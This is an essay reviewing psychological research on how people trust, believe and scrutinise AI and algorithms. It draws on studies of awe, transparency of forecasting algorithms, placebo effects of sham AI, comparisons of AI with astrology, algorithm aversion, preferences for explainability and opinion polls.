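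A more basic problem with applying these experiments to AI is that the awe was unrelated to the argument. A memory of the Grand Canyon gives no reason to think an exam proposal is wise. Someone in awe of a chatbot is in awe of the source of the argument, which may make the argument seem better. Griskevicius and colleagues think that awe evolved to help people take in information that does not fit their understanding of the world. If so, an awed user would probably pay close attention to what a chatbot writes. But people can pay close attention without being critical, as a stage magician's audience often does.

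### Awe and seeing minds

Awe might also affect how people judge AI by leading them to see a mind behind it. In *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, Valdesolo and Graham (2014) report five studies in which awe increased belief in the supernatural or made people more likely to see human intention in random events. They suggest that awe makes uncertainty harder to bear, and that people respond by supposing somebody is in charge. This would fit with Tully and colleagues' account, in which people with lower AI literacy credit AI with human qualities.

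But the findings have not replicated well. Graziosi and colleagues tried three ways of inducing awe: nature videos with 625 people, writing about a memory with 570, and virtual reality with 91. All three produced more awe than their comparison conditions. In the virtual reality study, people rose slowly from a building until they could see the whole Earth, and the comparison was sitting in a plain white room.

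This awe did not change the outcomes relevant here. In one task, participants judged whether strings of digits came from a person or a computer, and awe did not make them choose a person more often. In the first two studies, they also rated the mental capacities of several beings and things, including a robot, a dog and God, and awe made no significant difference to their overall ratings.

Graziosi and colleagues then repeated Valdesolo and Graham's first study with the original videos and 300 participants, two and a half times as many as before. Belief that supernatural forces control events averaged 4.75 after the awe video, 4.39 after an amusing one and 3.99 after a dull interview. The average after the awe video was significantly higher than after the interview (*p* = .028) but not significantly different from the average after the amusing video, so watching something enjoyable may have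 mattered more than awe. Graziosi and colleagues report that an in-person replication with 299 people, which Valdesolo helped conduct, had virtually the same results.

These replications did not test persuasion, so they are not direct evidence against Griskevicius and colleagues' result, but they are a reason for caution about Study 5. Graziosi and colleagues found that people who reported more awe also tended to score higher on several of the outcomes, even though inducing awe generally did not change those outcomes. Some people may be more prone both to awe and to the beliefs being measured. The link between awe and receptivity could have a similar explanation, in which case making AI more awe-inspiring would not make people want it more.

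### Competence, consciousness and advice

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human, that people can credit a system with competence without crediting it with feelings. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that calling a model a companion changes which mental capacities people think it has.

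*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested which of these beliefs predicts taking a chatbot's advice. In July and August 2024, the study asked 410 Americans to rate how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of each of 20 mental states. Half concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and half experience, such as happiness and guilt. On scales from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. About 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating for consciousness.

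The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, as were the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time.

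People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice considerably more often. Those who thought it was more conscious took its advice slightly less often, if anything (a correlation of −0.10), and those who thought it had more feelings also took it slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional machine may seem more volatile or biased, and so a worse source of facts.

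Tully and colleagues' explanation of why people want to use AI can't easily be extended to whether they believe it. They argue that people with lower AI literacy are more likely to credit AI with human qualities such as emotions, and their data show that these people also rate its capabilities lower. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who attributed more feelings or less intelligence to a machine tended to take less of its advice. A person who knows little about AI might therefore be unusually keen to have it write a love poem but unusually reluctant to accept its answer about the population of Colombia.

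That is still a prediction, because Colombatto and colleagues measured neither AI literacy nor the sense of magic. Their ratings of intelligence also covered general abilities such as planning, while Tully and colleagues asked about particular tasks such as driving a car. Both sets of results are correlations, so changing someone's opinion of a chatbot's intelligence might not change how much of its advice they take.

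The experiment also did not measure whether participants checked the advice, because they had no answer key and could judge it only by what they already knew. Those who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it more often, and participants followed it about as often in the last 20 questions as in the first 20.

The experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on what people say about trust. Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), yet they were no more likely to take it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, found a different mismatch with advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice persuaded them just as much.

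## What people assume about workings they cannot see

In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice. Few users can see how sophisticated the method behind a piece of advice is, so they have to guess. If they usually assume that a hidden method is sophisticated, opacity could raise their opinion of a system even if they feel no awe and don't think it is beyond explanation. Several experiments help test this idea, though they mostly measured how far people followed or believed a system, not whether they checked it.

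### Judging profound what one cannot follow

*The Guru Effect* (Sperber, 2010) describes a similar guess among readers of difficult books. People normally consider obscure writing a fault, but Sperber thinks that readers of certain admired intellectuals all too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". The blogger mon0, in *Runaway Authority*, quotes a longer version of the abstract, in which Sperber says he learned that obscurity inspires awe by living in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida.

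Sperber says that readers who aren't competent to judge a text should refrain from judging it, but that a guru's readers count their own failure to understand in the author's favour. He traces this to the ordinary psychology of trust and interpretation.

Such trust is often reasonable. A student who cannot follow a page of quantum mechanics has good reason to think it important, because physicists who can follow it have checked it and engineers have built working devices with it. The page's difficulty is no evidence of its importance, since nonsense would be just as hard to follow. Trust is much less reasonable when an obscure text's reputation comes from people who could not follow it either.

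Sperber argues that these tendencies can lead to runaway overappreciation when many people share them. For example, a student baffled by a lecture might nod because everyone else is nodding, and the next student would then see one more apparent endorsement. Similarly, a manager who can't judge a forecasting program may choose it because five other firms use it, without knowing that the managers there couldn't judge it either.

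The guru effect applies less directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer is usually easy to read and only the process behind it is obscure. Users can judge the answer on its merits, which they could not do with a statement they didn't understand. The closer parallel is advice given as a bare number or recommendation, because people have little basis for judging it except their assumptions about its source.

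### How far advice moves people

Researchers often study such advice by asking for an estimate before and after a participant sees it. They can then calculate the weight on advice, the measure from 0 to 1 of how far the participant moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 400, receives advice of 500 and settles on 450, they have moved halfway to the advice, so its weight is 0.5.

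The formula gives a negative result if the participant moves away from the advice and a result above 1 if they overshoot it. Researchers commonly change such values to 0 and 1, respectively. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. The Cologne researchers whose experiments follow scored these cases as 0, so a participant who agreed with the algorithm from the start would count as having ignored it.

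### The same forecasts with three descriptions

Four researchers at the University of Cologne built a program that recommended which spare parts a large equipment manufacturer should keep in stock. The company explained the method to its planners because it expected them to follow the recommendations more closely if they understood it. The planners liked this openness, but the researchers did not know whether it had the expected effect. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on the question.

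The first study took place in October 2019 with 541 students in a management class. Over 15 rounds, the students chose spare parts to take to a bicycle repair without exceeding a weight limit. They knew each part's weight and the probability that the repair would need it. An algorithm recommended a selection by dividing each part's probability by its weight and taking the parts with the highest results until it reached the limit. This method doesn't always find the best selection, but it did in these rounds.

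Students who knew only that an algorithm had produced the advice adopted it in full about 77% of the time, compared with about 69% for those who also read an explanation of the method. Students who read the explanation rated the algorithm lower for technical competence (5.3 out of 7 instead of 5.7) and reliability (4.6 instead of 5.0). Yet about 95% of the 450 students who answered the question had said they would want to know how such an algorithm worked.

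Students rated the algorithm about equally understandable with the explanation (5.2) and without it (5.3). Those without it apparently felt they had a fair idea of what the algorithm was doing, although nobody had told them.

*Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020), a short paper by the same group, found much the same in a laboratory forecasting task. When participants learned how a simple but optimal algorithm worked, they understood it better but valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

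These results might mean that people dislike explanations, or that they dislike finding out that a method is simple. The main experiment in the 2021 paper, run in May 2020 with 509 people recruited online, separates these possibilities. Participants saw charts of demand for ten products over ten periods and forecast demand in the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. More accurate final forecasts earned them more money.

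Everyone saw the same ten forecasts from the algorithm. One group learned only that an algorithm had computed them. A second group learned that the algorithm averaged the past ten periods, and saw the formula. The last group learned that it was a neural network, and received an introduction to how such networks work and the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast. The researchers had in fact trained a network on 100,000 similar demand histories, and it gave the same forecasts as the ten-period average.

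| Description of the method | Weight on advice | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 units |
| Simple average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 units |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 units |

If someone first forecast 900 units and the algorithm forecast 1,000, these weights would lead to a final forecast of about 949 in the group without a description, 937 in the group that knew about the average and 956 in the group that knew about the network. Compared with the group without a description, the average group gave the advice significantly less weight (*p* < .001) and the network group gave it significantly more (*p* = .019). Explanations therefore don't always reduce the use of advice, and here the effect depended on what people learned from them.

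People who received no description behaved more like those who thought a neural network was being used than like those who knew about the average, as they would if they assumed the hidden method was fairly sophisticated. Haubitz and colleagues support this interpretation with a survey in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), in which 226 people explained what an algorithm is. About 42% described a set of mathematical equations and 26% a step-by-step procedure, while only 14% described a single formula or piece of logic.

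The survey is weak support because a step-by-step procedure can be as simple as a recipe, and because how people define an algorithm may differ from what they would expect of a forecasting program. A weight of about half could also mean that people without a description had no view of the method and tended to compromise. Asking them, before they revised their forecasts, how they thought the algorithm worked would have been more informative.

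The group given no description understood the method least but gave its advice less weight than the neural network group did, so a lack of understanding does not by itself explain the results. This differs from the simplest form of the guru effect, in which the least comprehensible source seems the most profound. Participants seem to have responded to how sophisticated they thought the method was, and a partly understood neural network may impress people more than a method they know nothing about.

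Participants may also have discounted the simple average because they had already seen the ten past values on a chart and felt that averaging them added nothing new, whereas an unexplained algorithm might have used information they lacked. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, but a formula is more accurate than estimating an average by eye from a jagged line, and the extra errors in the simple-average group show that the advice was still useful.

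### When people know what the task needs

Haubitz and colleagues also asked the two groups given a description of the method whether it was too simple, appropriate or too complex for the task. Participants gave the method's advice about 15 percentage points less weight for each step toward "too simple" in their ratings on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the method too complex gave its advice about as much weight as those who thought it appropriate. However, the researchers asked this after the final forecasts, so some participants may have called the method too simple because they wanted to justify ignoring its advice.

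*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the paper, adds an experiment that helps with this question. In September 2021, the researchers repeated the forecasting task but first told participants that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level. Participants who understood this could work out that an average was a suitable method. The complex method was now a linear regression, which fits a straight line to past demand to look for a trend.

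This time, describing the method did not significantly change how much weight people gave the advice or how accurate their forecasts were. The average error was 118 units in the group without a description and 121 in the group that knew the method was a simple average. People who still thought a method too simple again gave its advice less weight, but people overall no longer gave advice less weight because it came from a simple average.

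So the simple method's disadvantage in the first experiment may have come largely from participants' ignorance of the task. If they did not know whether demand had hidden patterns, they had some reason to prefer a method that might find them. Most people who ask a chatbot a medical or legal question are in a similar position, since they do not know what a good answer requires. If this explanation is right, they should be more inclined than a doctor or lawyer to assume that the system is doing something clever.

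People given no description of the algorithm rated their understanding of it at 5.05 in this experiment, compared with 3.65 in the first, though neither group had learned how it worked. The information about demand probably made it easier to guess, and people seem to have counted a guess as understanding. This is a further sign that people make assumptions about workings they can't see, though it doesn't show what they assume.

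The published article also shows that the difference in the first experiment came from people ignoring the advice completely. Participants who knew about the simple average did so in 42% of their decisions, compared with 23% in the group given no description and 20% in the neural network group. Disappointment with the method therefore led many people to reject the advice outright rather than move a little less toward it, and rejecting advice this way does not involve scrutinizing it.

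### Doubt that would have been justified

The advice in the Cologne experiments was the best available, so people who gave it less weight generally did worse. In the first experiment, copying all of the algorithm's forecasts would have produced an average error of 66 units, far below that of any group. Even the people who knew nothing about the method relied on the algorithm's advice too little. Hiding the method brought them closer to the right amount of reliance, but only because the method was good.

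The design cannot show whether hiding a method also suppresses justified doubts. Suppose demand for a new product rises by 10 units each period, from 100 to 190. An algorithm that averages those ten periods would forecast 145, although the next value should be about 200. A person who knows the method can see why the forecast is too low and predict the same mistake for every growing product. Someone who doesn't know it can still see that 145 looks odd on the chart, but might think the algorithm has detected a coming slump.

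Researchers could test this by giving participants some products with steady demand and some with a trend. If hiding the method prevents only unjustified doubt, people with and without the description should correct the bad forecasts equally often. People without the description should correct fewer of them if hiding the method also prevents justified doubt. The Cologne experiments included no products with a trend. They also recorded how people used the advice, but not whether anyone calculated an average to check it.

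Other experiments suggest that learning how an algorithm works can have quite different effects. *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants received sales forecasts from a product manager and from a data scientist who used an algorithm, and decided how much to rely on each. In the second experiment, more information about the algorithm increased reliance on it, but only up to a point.

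This doesn't necessarily contradict the Cologne results. Unlike an average of ten numbers, a data scientist's own forecasting algorithm may still sound sophisticated after it is explained. Pinzger's participants also chose between two advisers, while the Cologne participants weighed an algorithm against their own forecasts.

People can react differently to the same system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a working program that detected emotions in users' writing. Showing users more about how it worked led some to think it more accurate and others to think it less accurate. The title suggests that some users already had a theory about the program and that the extra information undermined it.

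### A meter that moved at random

In all these experiments, a real method produced the advice. Researchers can isolate the effect of people's assumptions more sharply by removing the method. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) did this with a web page called the E-meter, which supposedly measured the mood of a person's writing. As users wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, a gauge moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight overall drift in one direction.

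The 12 participants gave the E-meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7 ("slightly accurate"), and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. They were rating a claim about their own moods, which each of them was best placed to judge.

Many participants tested the E-meter. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times and concluded that it associated family and trust with good feelings. Another added more positive words to see whether the rating would improve. A failure to check therefore does not fully explain why people accepted the random gauge.

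Their tests were too small to show that the gauge was random. A gauge with an even chance of rising after each word would rise after two cheerful words in a row one time in four, and a person who stopped there would think it worked. Typing the same paragraph twice would have been a much better test, because a real mood detector should give similar readings and a random one probably would not.

Users also explained away the meter's wrong readings. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with", much as a chatbot user might blame the prompt. A participant who had written about one bad event and two good ones first called the meter somewhat inaccurate, then decided it was rather accurate. Another added positive words to a gloomy paragraph, saw no change and found the meter's lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive".

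Three participants wrote as if the meter could detect feelings that their words didn't show. One thought the writing alone should have produced a neutral or only slightly negative reading, but the meter gave a very negative one. The participant remarked that the week had in fact been emotionally hard. Participants could therefore take a reading that didn't match the text as evidence of deeper insight, so very few readings could count against the meter.

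Springer and colleagues describe a related result from an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its description of them, but they hesitated to do so even when they disagreed with it. One user accepted the description because "that's who the system says I am". This reluctance is more direct evidence about scrutiny than the accuracy ratings are. But complete ignorance of the method can't explain the users' deference, because the researchers had told them that KnowMe compared their choice of words with established personality surveys.

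The E-meter study was only a small pilot, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the participants came through the researchers' own contacts, and the researchers revised the page after each of those four. No comparison group saw the same gauge with a different description. People tend to look for patterns in random events, so the participants might have believed just as readily in a gauge described as a toy. The study shows that people can test a fake system and still believe in it, but not how much the word "algorithm" contributed to that belief.

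### Help from an AI that did not exist

Larger studies have used this kind of comparison to look for a placebo effect, named after the improvement patients may report when they take a pill with no active ingredient. In an earlier study by Kosch and colleagues, *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)*, people solved word puzzles with what they thought was help from an adaptive AI, though no AI was involved. They expected to do better with it, and afterwards they still thought it had helped.

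In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bad description could cancel such expectations. They analysed data from 64 people who identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on participants' fingers measured their stress, and participants believed that an AI would adjust the pace to it in half of the 400 trials. Some read that this system was reliable and had improved people's performance. Others read that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. The task was the same with or without the supposed AI.

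Participants' estimates before and after the task averaged about 142 of 200 letters correct with the AI and 130 without it. The negative description made no clear difference to these estimates. Participants did slightly better when they believed the AI was on, with 90.1% of answers correct instead of 89.4% and a response time of 604 milliseconds instead of 611. They had therefore estimated a gain in accuracy of about 6 percentage points, when the measured gain was less than 1.

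Doing the task partly corrected this expectation. On a scale where 50 meant no difference in speed, participants' average rating fell from about 62 before the task to about 55 afterwards. Even after 400 trials, they still thought on average that the AI, which did nothing, had made them a little faster.

Kloft and colleagues used a standard model of quick decisions to find out why performance improved. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for each answer until it reaches a threshold, and a lower threshold gives faster but more careless answers. Participants gathered evidence faster and set a slightly higher threshold when they thought the AI was on, although the researchers had expected people who thought they had a helpful AI to lower theirs. Belief in the AI therefore did not make participants careless about the letters, but the sham system gave no answers to accept or reject,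 so the experiment can't show whether they would have been equally careful with its advice.

The small improvement may also have had little to do with belief. When Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed that an AI was adjusting the pace, and another 27 said they had only partly believed it. The effect on speed was about the same whatever people said they had believed. The sceptics may have doubted the AI only in hindsight, or a screen saying that a system is active may make people more alert even if they doubt it.

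A follow-up study by Kloft and colleagues suggests that their original conclusion, that people expect AI to help them whatever they read about it, is too strong. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, puts the original conclusion this way in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*: "we can't make them AI doomers simply by telling them a program doesn't work".

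In that study, 90 people online read the negative description and predicted how they would do. About half had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. They expected almost no difference in their number of correct answers with and without the AI, though they were still mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance. The others expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI. The negative description therefore seemed not to lower people's expectations partly because some of them had not taken it in.

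Judging by their explanations, many participants relied on their general idea of what AI does, even though they had read that this particular system made performance worse. One expected help from the AI because "it will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". Of 180 statements about expected speed and performance, 91 expressed trust in AI or described it as a helpful assistant, 44 expressed uncertainty and only 13 expressed distrust.

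Descriptions can matter more when they concern a system's motives. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people all talked to the same mental health chatbot, built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Beforehand, some were told that it was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Most of those who expected a caring chatbot said afterwards that it was caring, and those who had been told it had no motives said it had none. Users could read everything the chatbot wrote but could not tell from the text whether it cared about them, so they had little reason to abandon what they had been told.

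### AI predictions and horoscopes

If people give credit to a method they can't see, they might do so for any source that seems to have hidden knowledge. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared belief in AI with belief in astrology and personality psychology. The 238 participants filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. They then received predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from their personality. All the predictions were fictitious, and they were favourable for half of the participants and unfavourable for the other half.

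Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction seemed. In the study's reference group, who received favourable predictions, the estimated validity rating for the AI's prediction was 5.1 out of 7. Astrological predictions scored about 0.7 points lower, while personality-based ones scored about the same as the AI's. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the source, which is a larger difference than the one between AI and astrology.

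People who believed the astrological prediction more also tended to believe the AI's prediction more, as did people with stronger belief in the paranormal. Participants' scores on the paranormal belief scale ranged from 15 to 95, and someone who scored 20 points higher would on average rate the AI's prediction about 0.4 points more valid. Lee and colleagues borrow the term "rational superstition" for this trust in a supposedly rational technology. They conclude that mental shortcuts and intuition drive belief in AI predictions more than critical evaluation does.

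The link between AI and astrology ratings is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce a correlation between any two sources. Ratings of the AI prediction were more strongly associated with ratings of the personality-based prediction than with ratings of the astrological one. Whether the predictions were favourable could also add to the correlation, because people who received good news had a reason to rate all three sources highly. Lee and colleagues do not list the kind of news a person received among their controls for this analysis.

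The result for paranormal belief is harder to dismiss, because that scale did not ask about the predictions and the analysis adjusted for whether the news was good or bad. It is still a correlation, and a general tendency to agree with questionnaire items could account for part of it. People with positive attitudes to AI also found the AI's prediction more valid. That association was about as strong, and it is not superstitious to expect more from a technology one thinks well of.

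Lee and colleagues expected people who think more analytically to distinguish better between AI and astrology. They measured analytical thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and with questions about how much people enjoy thinking. People who scored higher did not find the AI's prediction significantly more or less valid, and if anything believed it slightly more (*p* = .065). But even a careful thinker had almost nothing to check the prediction against, because participants had no record of the AI's past predictions and could not yet know how their own investments would turn out.

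## When not understanding a system makes people suspicious

Participants in the Cologne experiments gave more weight to an unexplained algorithm than to one they knew was a simple average, but other studies have found that people avoid an algorithm because they can't see how it works. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to rely on algorithms, particularly those that outperform people. People can avoid an algorithm without scrutinizing it.

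### Doctors are hard to explain too

Patients can't see how either a doctor or an AI system reaches a diagnosis. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) argues that people avoid medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. The paper reports five experiments with 2,699 participants and a further test with online advertisements.

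In one of the experiments described in Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, explained it in writing, and then rated their understanding again. In the 2020 version of the results, the average rating for the doctor fell from 5.1 to 4.5 out of 7. The rating for the algorithm fell only from 4.0 to 3.8, which was not significant. People apparently knew from the start that they had little idea how the algorithm worked, but noticed the gaps in their knowledge of the doctor's method only when they tried to explain it.

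The evidence for this illusion is that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after writing explanations, which doesn't show how good the explanations were. They still thought they understood the doctor better than the AI system. They may have been partly right, because a patient can ask a doctor for reasons and get an answer in familiar terms.

Two later experiments tested whether a brief explanation makes people more willing to use the algorithm. Some participants saw a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. One diagram showed an algorithm comparing the patient's mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. In one experiment, the diagram raised willingness to use the algorithm from 4.6 to 5.3 out of 7, level with willingness to use the doctor. In the other, willingness rose from 4.7 to 5.5 but stayed below the doctor's 6.1.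 A lack of understanding therefore seems to explain some of people's reluctance, but not always all of it.

The advertisements were for a real skin cancer app, and Google displayed them about 14,000 times. One said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. People clicked on the more detailed advertisement about 6.4% of the times it was displayed, compared with 3.3% for the vaguer one. This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but a click shows only interest, and Google may have shown the two advertisements to different kinds of people.

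Unlike the description of the simple average in Cologne, these explanations made people keener on the algorithm, probably because comparing a mole with known cancers sounds like a sensible way to diagnose cancer.

The diagrams may also have created an illusion of understanding. In one experiment, people who saw the diagram rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who did not. One picture is unlikely to have taught them enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, a study of AI used in preparing intravenous drugs, likewise found that explaining the process raised patients' trust. Neither result shows that an explanation leads people to check a system more, and people who feel they understand it might well check it less.

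### When accuracy outweighs an explanation

People usually say they want AI to be explainable, especially when a lot depends on it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in each of 20 uses, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a person.

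Parole and photo albums differ in more than their stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues then varied the stakes within the same use of AI. They also varied scarcity, such as whether there was enough vaccine for everyone. The 84 participants rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high (by about 0.9 points) and when the resource was scarce (by about 0.5 points).

The preference for explainable AI changed when more explainability meant less accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations more. A larger study of 1,344 Americans found the same pattern, although stakes and scarcity had extremely small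 effects when each person saw only one combination of them.

The preference for accuracy was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The choice was also rather artificial, since an AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself, and a perfectly accurate one makes no errors for an explanation to expose. Real users don't know how accurate a system is unless somebody has checked it. The slider results therefore show that people preferred accuracy to explanation, but not that they would leave a fallible system unexamined when it matters most.

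*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in Britain that spent five days considering similar choices. The 36 jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects. This suggests that the stakes matter less than what a person can do with the reasons. A rejected job applicant can use them to prepare a better application, while a patient may mainly want the right treatment.

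### Which questions need an answer

People also expect explanations more in some subjects than in others. *Science Demands Explanation, Religion Tolerates Mystery* (Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo, 2020) used 70 "why" questions from a website, such as why calcium helps to treat osteoporosis and why demons are so powerful. About half of the 208 participants rated how much each question demanded an explanation, and the rest rated how acceptable "It's a mystery" was as an answer. On seven-point scales, participants rated the demand for explanation about 1.4 points higher for scientific questions than for religious ones, and the acceptability of "It's a mystery" about 1.8 points lower. Ratings for health and mathematics were much like those for science, while those for psychology and philosophy fell between science and religion.

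Liquin and colleagues tested whether people see less need to explain religious claims simply because they doubt them. They had 324 people each rate one scientific and one religious question whose premises they believed about equally strongly. "It's a mystery" still scored higher for religion (3.2 out of 7) than for science (1.9). The belief that an answer was beyond human comprehension accounted for more of this difference than any other attitude they measured.

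The seven subjects Liquin and colleagues tested did not include AI or other technology. Their results suggest that people's tolerance for mystery about AI would depend on which subject a question resembles. "Why did the program flag this mole?" is close to a health question, so people would probably want a proper answer. "Why did the chatbot lose its temper?" is closer to a psychology question, and people might more readily accept that nobody knows. If so, people who think a chatbot has a mind would tolerate mystery in it more than people who see it as software.

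Nussberger and colleagues' participants seem to have applied a standard closer to the scientific one, since they considered explanations important even for accurate systems. But Liquin and colleagues found that wanting an explanation and rejecting mystery were at most weakly related. A person could therefore want to know why a bank's program refused a loan and still accept being told that no one can explain it.

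### What might tip people towards suspicion

Experiments by Nussberger and colleagues showed that high stakes make people say they want explanations. It is reasonable to guess that high stakes also make people check more, but the experiments did not test this.

In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. These people had a reason to doubt the algorithm, but they responded by choosing another forecaster rather than examining the algorithm's forecasts more closely.

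There is only partial evidence on whether people's suspicion of an opaque system depends on the human alternatives. Nussberger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who found a joke-recommending program opaque avoided its suggestions even though they knew it did better than humans. Cadario and colleagues compared attitudes to doctors and algorithms, but did not test what happens when no doctor is available. People might be less suspicious of an opaque system if the only alternative is no advice, but this is conjecture.

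An unfavourable outcome probably makes people suspicious too. In Lee and colleagues' study of fictitious predictions, people found bad news about their future investing less believable than good news, whatever its supposed source. The study tested belief, and it is a conjecture that bad news also leads people to investigate, but a case that Nussberger and colleagues describe suggests that it can. When a Covid-19 vaccination plan put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Campolo and Crawford had worried about this kind of excuse, but in this case it didn't stop people from finding out how the formula worked.

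Distrust of a system's maker is the least tested of these influences. In the September 2026 edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll did not ask whether this distrust led them to examine those companies' products more carefully.

### Widespread use and widespread worry

Americans are using AI more while worrying about it more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,397 adults for its March 2026 edition and found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought so in late September, and only 8% thought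 it was developing too slowly.

Many people who use AI also distrust it. In the March poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 27% said they had never used AI. Even if everyone who had never used AI was among the distrustful, about 49% of adults had used it and did not generally trust the information it gave them.

The March poll also gives some support to the idea that people distrust what they don't understand. Among those who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 44% hardly ever trusted its information, compared with 20% to 25% in the other groups. But people who said they knew a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned about AI (50%, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything). Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more fearful, but they tested people's knowledge, while the poll's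 respondents rated their own.

General worry about AI often concerns things unrelated to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose that checking an answer takes 10 minutes and that acting on a wrong one would waste an hour. If the user thinks the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, not checking loses an average of 6 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. At 20%, the average loss is 12 minutes, and checking becomes worthwhile. A belief that chatbots often invent facts gives the user a reason to raise the estimate from 10% to 20%, but a fear that AI will destroy jobs or threaten human survival does not.

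Even with that belief, people may not check an answer if checking seems difficult. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI was reliable, but only 20% said it was easy to verify. If checking the answer in the example took 30 minutes, it wouldn't be worth doing even at a 20% chance of error. The user would have to accept the risk or do without the answer.

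People may also want someone else to check AI systems. In the March poll, 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read medical scans even if the AI were proven more accurate than a human, and only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Worry goes with support for scrutiny by doctors and regulators. Relying on experts may be sensible, because most people can't read a scan, but it doesn't mean people will check what a chatbot tells them.

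### Checking, refusal and rumour

The same suspicion can lead people to do different things. Three people might distrust an app that has just rated a mole low-risk. The first shows the mole to a dermatologist and learns more about the diagnosis. The second deletes the app and the third tells friends that its makers want to keep people away from doctors, but neither learns anything about the diagnosis.

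Rejecting a particular result can be a form of scrutiny when a person has reason to think it is wrong, but refusing to use a system at all leaves its errors undiscovered. Most studies of algorithm aversion measure something close to refusal to use a system. Polls can't easily identify such refusal. Labow reports that only 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but some of the others may have had no interest in the election or preferred a newspaper.

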